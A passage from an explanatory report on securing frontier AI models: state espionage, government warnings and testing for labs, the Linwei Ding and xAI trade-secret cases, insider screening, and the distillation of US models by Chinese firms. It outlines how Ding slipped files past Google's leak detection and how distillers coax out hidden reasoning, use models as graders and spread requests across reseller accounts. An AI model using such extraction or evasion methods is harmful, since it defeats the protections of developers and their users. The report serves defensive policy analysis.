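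*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a partial solution. Text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its answers and then lower the limit. The most capable model could have the strictest limit and give very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer. A model used only by the lab's own staff would be even easier to restrict.

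### Warnings and knowledge of methods

The NSA can follow a foreign hacking group abroad, but the government generally needs a court order or the company's consent to read traffic on an American AI company's private network. The agency may therefore see a group preparing an attack and never learn whether it succeeded, while the company may notice odd traffic but not know who is behind it. The company could consent to government monitoring, but its network also carries customers' conversations, and customers, especially foreign ones, might object.

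Intelligence services can warn AI companies about threats to their suppliers. If the NSA learned that a hacking group had been studying the firm that maintains a lab's login system, it could warn the lab, which could then check that firm's access the same day. Without the warning, the lab's staff would have no reason to single out that firm among hundreds of suppliers.

Some channels for such warnings exist. The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to work with industry on securing AI, and FBI counterintelligence agents can brief a company they think is at risk. But in early 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that the labs still had limited access to classified intelligence and no established way to coordinate their response to new threats. The partnerships in the June 2026 presidential memorandum may cover threat intelligence, but only for labs that choose to join.

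The first obstacle to sharing warnings is secrecy. People need a security clearance to read classified warnings, and a company needs a separate approval, called a facility clearance, to do classified work on its premises. Even a cleared head of security may be unable to tell engineers why they must shut down a server. An agency can write a less classified "tear-line" version for wider sharing, but it may leave out the detail that made the warning useful. Officials may also withhold a warning to protect surveillance, which may be why Jensen Huang never received a defensive briefing about Alice Huang.

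AI companies may keep quiet about attacks because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity or helping a competitor, and their lawyers may worry that sharing information with rivals breaks antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already coordinates some of the leading developers. Gekker and colleagues want a dedicated centre for sharing reports of attacks and near misses, like the centres that banks and energy companies have, with legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Their experts ranked better information sharing as the second most important of all the proposals.

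Intelligence services could also explain how foreign hackers and recruiters generally work, without revealing what they know about a particular attack. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the AI Security Center release unclassified accounts of the methods that states use against lab employees. Staff without clearances could read these accounts, but foreign spies could read them too and would presumably change their methods.

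Agencies will probably withhold some of their most valuable knowledge. RAND notes that states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can have it repaired, which protects the labs, or keep it secret and use it to spy abroad.

### Testing, checks and help during an attack

Companies already pay outsiders to attack their systems and report the weak points, a practice called red-teaming. RAND includes it from SL2 upwards and, at SL4, calls for testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. A government team could try methods that private testers don't have, and the new partnerships with labs may include such mock attacks. Gekker and colleagues propose a regular programme, which would need rules to protect both sides. An agency that uses its best tools on a company's network risks exposing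 them, and the company has to let government hackers close to its most valuable property.

Suppliers are difficult for a company to check alone. Contracts and company registers may show who officially owns a parts maker, but an informant might know that a foreign intelligence service has people inside the factory. Feith points out in his testimony that a supplier's being from an allied country does little to show that it is safe. Foxconn, for example, is Taiwanese and builds servers for American AI companies, but has long had large operations in China. Feith says the government needs a clearer picture of the foreign equipment already installed in data centres.

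The SL5 draft's rules for buildings borrow from those the Director of National Intelligence sets for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. These include double-door entrances that stop one person from following another inside, and shielding that blocks the faint radio signals computers give off. Under the draft, the company's own security chief certifies the site, and company vetting replaces government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against a state, and ask whether the government would have to take part.

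A case at OpenAI shows why the checks also have to cover offices. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee in the autumn of 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. He has not been convicted, and in that account prosecutors have not publicly tied him to a foreign government. RAND's SL3 already includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices around the weights, but executives discuss plans and research in many other rooms.

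During a break-in, an intelligence service can compare the attack with others, judge whether the hackers are likely to have a second way in, and trace where the data is going. The FBI can ask a court for a warrant to seize a computer in the United States that the hackers are using. It may also ask the company to leave the intruders alone for a while so that agents can study them. If the thief needs only 12.5 days to copy out the weights, a week of watching uses up more than half that time. A company that strictly limits outbound data can let agents watch for longer.

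Gekker and colleagues say existing plans for handling cyberattacks mostly do not cover model theft. They recommend that companies and officials rehearse their response to one and decide in advance who has the authority to disconnect a system. Otherwise, the engineers who notice the leak might spend hours finding an executive willing to take a profitable product offline.

In the United States, most of this help is voluntary. Gekker and colleagues cite section 1627 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 as a model for binding rules. It concerns security requirements for AI that the military buys, so such rules reach a lab only through its defence contracts. In Europe, the AI Act places legal duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary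 code of practice, which calls for extensive cybersecurity measures.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, identified no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. The best-known espionage cases of 2026 concerned other material. The former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January had taken documents, and the OpenAI charges concern recorded conversations.

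However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models. RAND does not attribute either leak to a foreign state.

The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals and pranksters haven't stolen a model, since they would probably try to sell it or post it online. It is much weaker evidence that spies haven't, because a state could run a stolen model in a closed facility for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never hears about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a theft, as would a government that learned of one through a secret source.

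The absence of a publicly known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20 per cent chance that such a theft, if it had happened, would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 26 per cent. These starting figures are invented, but any low chance of discovery gives a similarly small change.

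Some indirect evidence suggests that theft has not become routine. The White House says groups mainly in China have used tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models by collecting their answers. A company that already had the weights would have less need to do this. But a spy service might keep a stolen model secret even from Chinese companies, so this too is better evidence about companies than about states. Undetected theft remains a realistic possibility, and nobody outside government can reliably quantify it.

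### Feith's proposal

Feith wants a lasting "security compact" between the government and the leading labs. The government would provide classified warnings, help with investigations and staff vetting, and coordinate quickly with labs during an attack. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for access to sensitive systems, monitoring, contractor security, and incident response. Younger companies with important technology would get a lighter version, with a named counterintelligence contact and voluntary security checks. They could face stricter requirements if they took on classified information or government contracts.

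The exchange gives a lab a reason to accept rules that slow it down, because the lab gets something it can't buy. It would also give each side a known contact. Deciding what happens when a lab falls short is harder. If the compact is voluntary, the government's main sanction is to withhold its warnings, which would make a badly defended lab even easier to steal from. A binding compact would probably require Congress to act. Feith suggests including counterintelligence in any future federal rules for frontier AI, which could give the compact legal force.

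The government also needs enough staff to do its part. At a House hearing in July 2026, H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" the threat, according to Defense One. He attributed this to the shift of resources to counterterrorism after 2001. If NPR's sources are right about the vacancies on FBI counterintelligence squads, the bureau would struggle to give every important lab and start-up a contact with time to respond.

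### Should the government run the data centres?

Gekker and colleagues go further and propose housing some frontier AI work in government-secured sites. The Energy Department's national laboratories already protect nuclear materials and secret research, and could adapt those arrangements for AI. The economic argument for government help is that companies left to themselves will buy less protection than the public needs, because each extra layer of security costs them more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. The government could share the cost, or promise to buy services from AI companies that reach a given level of security.

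Government ownership does not guarantee safety, though, as the wartime atomic laboratories showed. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

Another objection is that the government itself might take the weights. RAND warns that a company's weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home. A lab would struggle to refuse its own government a copy if that government controlled the building. Independent courts and written limits on access would reduce this risk only if officials respected them.

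Hosting commercial models on American government sites poses practical problems, because customers need the models online at all hours and some foreign buyers might avoid them. These partnerships often involve contracts of more than 20 years, which is a long time to tie a fast-changing industry to one set of buildings. Strict security at the sites could also slow research and put off talented staff.

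A government site is most justified for a model that a lab keeps to itself and uses to speed up its own research. Few people need access to it, isolating it would lose the lab few sales, and a rival would gain a lot by stealing it. For a chatbot with millions of users, better security at the company's own data centres makes more sense.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the White House Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, with Jay Clayton as its head. Trump said it would keep the United States ahead in AI and consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

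The force is to review how the government currently learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. This is the part of its charter closest to weight security. The phrase "existing authorities" suggests better use of current powers, with no sign of a new right to inspect labs or monitor their networks. Clayton said the force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement.

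At its first meeting the force set up committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability. A separate council of science advisers, led by David Sacks, will study the risks. Clayton said afterwards that both commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" for AI companies. He cited the OpenAI case but, according to Asianet Newsable, did not call it state-sponsored. No published description of the force's remit mentions a programme to protect model weights.

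The choice of leaders could affect how much companies tell it. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton can direct the intelligence agencies to pay attention to the labs, which few earlier White House advisers on AI could have done. One of the other leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. So a lab that has just found intruders in its network may want a firm promise about who will see its report before it sends one.

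## Insiders, recruitment and know-how

A lab can keep its model weights on a sealed network, but it cannot seal off what its researchers know about how the model was trained. They are free to take much of that knowledge to a rival company, even a foreign one. An intelligence service that treats every such move as spying will spend its time investigating people who have done nothing wrong.

### Lawful and unlawful ways to acquire expertise

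| Method | Is it legal in the United States? |
|---|---|
| Open hiring | Usually. People may take general skills to a new job, but not trade secrets or confidential documents |
| Talent programmes, which offer experts money or posts to move to a country or return to it | Usually. An expert commits a crime by bringing stolen secrets, or by hiding the programme on a federal grant application |
| Consulting offers | Usually. An engineer may sell her opinion of published methods, but not her employer's secret ones |
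| Investment in a start-up | Usually, unless it breaks sanctions or the government blocks the deal |
| Recruitment by an intelligence service | No. A person who secretly works in the country under a foreign government's direction breaks the law |
| Theft by an employee acting for himself | No, whoever ends up with the material |

Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even if they take no documents with them. In most other jobs, an employer has little power to stop someone from leaving. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, voids nearly all agreements that bar people from working for a competitor.

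Consulting is harder to judge because a legal arrangement can gradually become an illegal one. A recruiter might pay an engineer $500 for a summary of published research, then ask for a little more about his employer with each new assignment. The engineer may not know who is paying, and his company's computers will have no record of the work if he writes at home from memory. A counterintelligence officer who has heard of the same client from another company could warn him before he gives away anything valuable.

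Courts have confirmed few recent cases of recruitment by a foreign service in this area. The allegation that Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang remains untested. Prosecutors also accused John Harold Rogers, a former senior adviser to the Federal Reserve, of conspiring to steal confidential documents for Chinese intelligence agents. He was acquitted of that charge in February 2026, but not of a lesser charge of lying to investigators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026).

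### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND has extended its work on model weights to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that these insights are hard to secure mainly because they are spread out. Weights can stay on a few servers, but a lab's methods are in code, slides, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with them.

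A valuable idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Experts who took part in the study said that even the transformer's attention mechanism, a central part of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights, but they do not prevent people from revealing ideas in conversation.

Better methods also reduce the need for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab with methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power for the same result. A country that cannot buy enough chips therefore has a strong reason to want the methods.

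Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a thief who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, and competitors may discover the same method within weeks. If the method stays secret, however, it can improve every model the thief trains later, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. For example, labs make chatbots more helpful by training them on people's ratings of their answers. A thief who had learned that technique before it was published could have used it to improve every model he trained afterwards.

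An intelligence service should not assume that a rival lab caught up by stealing, because the lab's own researchers may have made the advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using far less computing power, partly because of improved algorithms. After Ding's arrest in 2024, the analyst Hannas named algorithms as China's other big deficit besides chips, in GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*, but that view is now outdated.

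The study lists 44 ways to acquire insights. Six were not on the earlier list for weights, including exploiting former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about human intelligence, and they thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. These ratings, like RAND's levels for weights, rest on expert judgement, but the best-known AI case also centred on an employee with legitimate access.

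### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, as a software engineer in 2019. Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021. He worked on software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres. Most of what follows comes from the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024).

Ding moved confidential files out of Google's network from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from the files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google had software to catch confidential data leaving the network, but the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that this method evaded it.

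The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer, including Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. They were not model weights. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's final figure as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The "more than two thousand pages" in other accounts apparently refers to the pages containing the trade secrets.

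About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent the next winter in China, where he helped Rongshu seek investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to make software for training large models. He pitched Zhisuan on 24 November at a Beijing conference held by MiraclePlus, a programme that supports start-ups. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. Ding did not tell Google about either company.

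Google first noticed a problem in early December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he had. On the same day, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work, although he was in China. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) quotes the indictment's account of those scans.

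Ding still had the earlier files in his first account, and later that month he downloaded them to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, then resigned by email on 26 December. Three days later Google learned of his pitch in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January, the day before his flight, and opened his two personal accounts under a second warrant a week later. Agents arrested him in March.

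### What the FBI added

According to the public record, Google was mostly responsible for discovering the theft, but it did so late. The first upload had been in its logs for 19 months. If the company had searched Ding's older activity on 8 December instead of accepting his word, it would probably have found the rest three weeks earlier. Google also automatically checked for staff whose badge and network login were in different places, but it discovered the borrowed badge only when investigators reviewed camera footage.

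Google's records alone would have shown the uploads and badge scans, but not that Ding was running a competing company in China, the fact that prompted the full search. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment who told Google about the pitch. It could have been the FBI, but it could just as easily have been an investor in the audience or a colleague.

An intelligence service could have learned about Zhisuan without a secret source. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" and advertised Google's technology. Someone who followed Chinese start-up events and knew where the founders worked might have spotted him. The FBI's clearest contribution came afterwards, when search warrants let agents examine private accounts and find the stolen files still there, which disproved Ding's signed statement.

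### The conviction and the partial acquittal

A San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. A theft conviction requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner and carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or one of its agents.

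Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application in late 2023 to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai. He wrote that he would help China develop computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations build a supercomputer and develop chips.

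In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage. Prosecutors had identified the thefts as uploads made between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of the evidence of contact with the Chinese state dated from the autumn of 2023. Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer Ding's earlier intentions from his later plans. He also told prosecutors at a hearing that they had never presented the December 2023 download to the jury as a theft, Courthouse News reported. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence.

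An intelligence report of earlier contact between Ding and Chinese officials might have filled the gap, if such contact occurred and the US government was willing to reveal the report in court. The published evidence better fits the explanation that Ding wanted to found a company and sought Chinese government support once he had one. The Chinese state might still have benefited from the theft, but an intelligence service that assumed someone had directed it from the start would have looked for a handler who may not have existed.

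Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

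The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Proving a link to a foreign state has been difficult in other cases too. In July 2026 the department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

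The government has also used sanctions, which don't require a criminal trial. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan start-up money for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denied investing and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry said the country's AI progress came from its own research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

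### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li's case involves two American competitors, xAI and OpenAI. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's company, in 2024 and helped develop its chatbot, Grok. Cumhuriyet's *xAI'nin OpenAI'ye açtığı ticari sır davası reddedildi* reports that he then received a job offer from OpenAI and sold millions of dollars' worth of xAI shares, though he says he sold them before the offer. xAI accused him of taking trade secrets and sued both him and OpenAI.

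Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had described misconduct by eight former employees who had moved to OpenAI, but none by OpenAI itself. She dismissed the suit again on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. Lin also criticised xAI for equating questions about a candidate's past work with a request for trade secrets, according to Sabah's *Elon Musk'ın şirketi xAI'ın 'ticari sırlarını çaldığı' iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*. Her ruling doesn't settle whether Li took anything.

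No public evidence connects the dispute to a foreign state, and no intelligence service is known to have helped either company. xAI could check its own records to see which files Li copied and when, but it would need other evidence of what he said in an interview at OpenAI, which a civil court can order companies and witnesses to provide. Unless a foreign connection emerges, counterintelligence officers have little reason to take on such a case.

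### Briefings, checks and access limits

The cheapest protection is a briefing, in which an FBI agent or company security officer can explain how recruiters make contact, why a generous fee for an easy report is suspicious, and which subjects to avoid at conferences. Briefings help people avoid accidental leaks, one of the main worries of RAND's experts, but are unlikely to deter someone who has decided to steal. Google, for example, trained its staff to protect company secrets, and Ding had agreed in writing to do so.

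Employees also need someone to call after a strange approach, and they need to trust that they won't lose their job or visa for calling. An FBI contact can check whether other labs have reported the same person. A contact inside the company could help too. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge had no obvious reason to suspect a theft, but someone in security would have understood what the request might mean.

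The usual travel advice is to carry a clean laptop and expect searches or unusually friendly strangers. Google went further and automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China and certain other countries. This can protect the company's network if someone seizes a laptop, but it couldn't protect the files Ding had already moved to a personal account.

Background checks at hiring can expose a false CV or an undisclosed employer, but they reveal little about what someone will do later. Ding's first known upload came three years after he joined, and Rongshu's emails came after that. A requirement to declare outside work gives a company grounds to act, but only once it discovers the undeclared work. Repeated checks of public company registers might help, especially for staff with the most sensitive access.

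Brass-Gershovich and colleagues most emphasise compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person knows only what the job requires. They set out five levels of protection, parallel to those for model weights. At the second level, teams avoid sharing sensitive research more widely than necessary. At the third, the company names each compartment and lists who may enter it, and at the fourth it separates compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Google already restricted the files Ding took to staff who needed them, including him. Stricter division could have reduced the amount he took, but engineers need some knowledge of the systems they work on.

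Monitoring becomes important at the third level, where software builds a profile of how each employee normally works and flags unusual behaviour. Fourth-level measures include "canary traps", in which each reader gets a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the reader who received it. Staff must also take holidays, because a stand-in may notice something that the absent employee has been hiding.

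RAND's researchers think labs can probably begin on the first three levels now. The fourth restricts travel and remote work and requires staff to report certain relationships. The fifth can include government vetting and on-site housing. The researchers advise labs that may one day need these levels to start planning early, because buildings and vetting systems take years to set up. The study does not specify which ideas labs should protect, and its experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the highest levels would justify the disruption.

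### Why most people a screen flags are innocent

Screening for recruited staff is difficult because very few people are recruited. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom have been recruited by a foreign service. The lab uses a screen that catches 80 per cent of recruits and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It will flag four of the five recruits and about 100 innocent people, so only about 4 per cent of those flagged are recruits. The fifth recruit passes and may now seem more trustworthy than before.

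The innocent group is so large that even a small error rate makes the screen produce many more false alarms than correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the lab would have to cut the share of innocent people it flags from 2 per cent to about 0.08 per cent. That would be very hard with signs such as late hours or large downloads, which have many ordinary causes.

A second screen helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the lab applied one with the same accuracy to the 104 people, it would expect to flag about three recruits and two innocent staff. In practice the mistakes often coincide. An engineer with a deadline may work at midnight and download ten times as much data as usual, so both screens could flag him for the same innocent reason.

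If an intelligence service learns from a reliable informant that one member of a lab's 20-person team is passing on documents, and tells the lab, the chance that any given member is guilty rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20. When the lab runs the original screen on that team, about two in three flags will be correct. One such report can therefore be more useful than another monitoring product, although services rarely have anything so specific.

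A lab should treat a flag as a reason to check a few records discreetly, and should not dismiss or accuse anyone on the basis of the flag alone. If each check takes two working days, 104 flags would occupy one investigator for most of a year. The lab should record how each check ends, so that it learns its own error rates instead of relying on the seller's figures. It also has to follow up when a check finds a real problem. Google's alert about Ding was correct, but the company initially accepted a signed promise.

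### What US law allows

If a lab screened only staff from one country to reduce false alarms, most of the people it screened would still be innocent. Even in the extreme case where all five recruits were among 1,000 employees born in China, the other 995 would be innocent. A foreign service that learned of the policy could also recruit someone born elsewhere, whom the lab would not be screening.

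Such a policy would usually also be illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin in hiring, dismissal and working conditions. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. This restriction protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents, but generally not people on temporary work visas.

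Both laws have exceptions. An employer can require citizenship if another law, an executive order or a government contract demands it, and can turn someone down for lacking a security clearance that the job legally requires. A private lab can't qualify for these exceptions just by calling its own work sensitive. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act also stops most private employers from using lie detectors, so a lab can't simply copy the government's vetting methods.

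Export controls do require some distinctions by nationality. An employer may need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. The employer can ask about immigration status for that purpose. But permanent residents are exempt, and Ding had become one in 2021, so the deemed export rules gave Google no reason to restrict him when he began copying files the following year.

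Suspicion of bias can weaken even a strong case. Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Earlier prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative had already made such doubts common. The case of Anthony Levandowski, who took trade secrets from Google's self-driving car project, partly counters them. Prosecutors charged him although no foreign state was involved, and his 18-month sentence was longer than Ding's, according to the US Department of Justice.

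A lab takes less risk if it applies the same checks to everyone with the same access and bases them on conduct. Ding moved confidential files to a personal account, ran an undeclared company and had a colleague scan his badge, all of which would have been equally suspicious wherever he was born.

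## Copying models through their outputs

A rival lab may need only a customer account to copy an AI model's abilities, unlike Linwei Ding, who could copy Google's files because he worked there. The lab can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Since February 2026, American companies and agencies have accused a growing list of Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Most of the public evidence comes from the accusing companies' customer records.

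### What one model can learn from another

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a question, such as a programming problem, and records its answer. Training then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make that answer more likely. After many thousands of examples, the student handles similar problems better. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

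During distillation, the teacher model's weights stay on its owner's servers. Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but it does little against distillation, which uses the answers the company sells.

The student gets better at the kinds of task the developer's questions cover, so if they are all about programming, it will probably learn little chemistry. It must also be fairly capable to begin with. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes experiments in which every run started with a student that had finished its general training, which takes many chips and a vast amount of text. Distillation can spare a lab much of the costly trial and error that comes after that training, but the lab still needs engineers, hardware and a decent model of its own.

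Current models often write out long reasoning before they reply, and companies usually show customers only a summary of it. OpenAI points out that the full reasoning can contain information missing from the answer. If the answer to a maths problem is 17, a student model that sees only the number learns little about the method. It would learn much more from three pages of false starts and corrections, so distillers try hard to make a model reveal its reasoning.

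Labs also use the model they are copying as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude, the company's model, grade answers against a marking scheme. A lab can have its own model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that Claude marks highly. Because the lab's model then learns from its own solutions instead of copying Claude's, it could in principle outperform Claude at a narrow task.

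Refusals are less likely than capabilities to carry over to the student model. A developer who wants useful training data discards the refusals, so the student may learn how to find software flaws without learning when to decline. OpenAI and Anthropic give this as a reason to treat distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one.

### How large campaigns stay hidden

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so buyers there turn to resellers, which the trade calls "transfer stations". A reseller holds a pool of accounts and passes its customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. Some requests travel through cloud companies,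 or through aggregators, which offer many firms' models over a single connection and may strip out details of the original customer.

A huge campaign can look modest in any single account. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, of secretly forwarding its customers' queries to Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports about 300,000 such queries in ten days, through 5,380 accounts mostly in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent fewer than six queries per day on average, and the queries were written by real people who thought they were talking to Kimi.

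According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic believes one of those users was affiliated with the Chinese military and wanted help analysing surveillance video of a particular person. If so, the trick also worked against China, because Moonshot passed that request to an American company.

A lab can also copy a model without querying it directly. Some foreign buyers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The original users had legitimate accounts and behaved normally, so the model's owner has almost no chance of detecting the copying.

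### The first accusations

In its first detailed account, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent.

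Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a lab "with high confidence", using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

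That sudden switch is hard to explain as ordinary customer demand, if Anthropic has grouped the accounts correctly. Outsiders can't check the grouping, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls, which it defended in the same post. Both interests are reasons to want an independent source for the figures, though they don't make the figures false.

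The White House endorsed the accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). He accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He also promised that the administration would work with American companies to identify such activity (PBS, 2026).

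Kratsios cited information the government had, which suggested that its evidence went beyond Anthropic's post. But his plan offered little to deter distillers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called it "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that Chinese labs would be worried. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, argued that the plan needed ways to hold the responsible companies to account and a policy on their access to advanced chips.

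### What the September advisory establishes

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had extracted "billions of tokens", the word fragments that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

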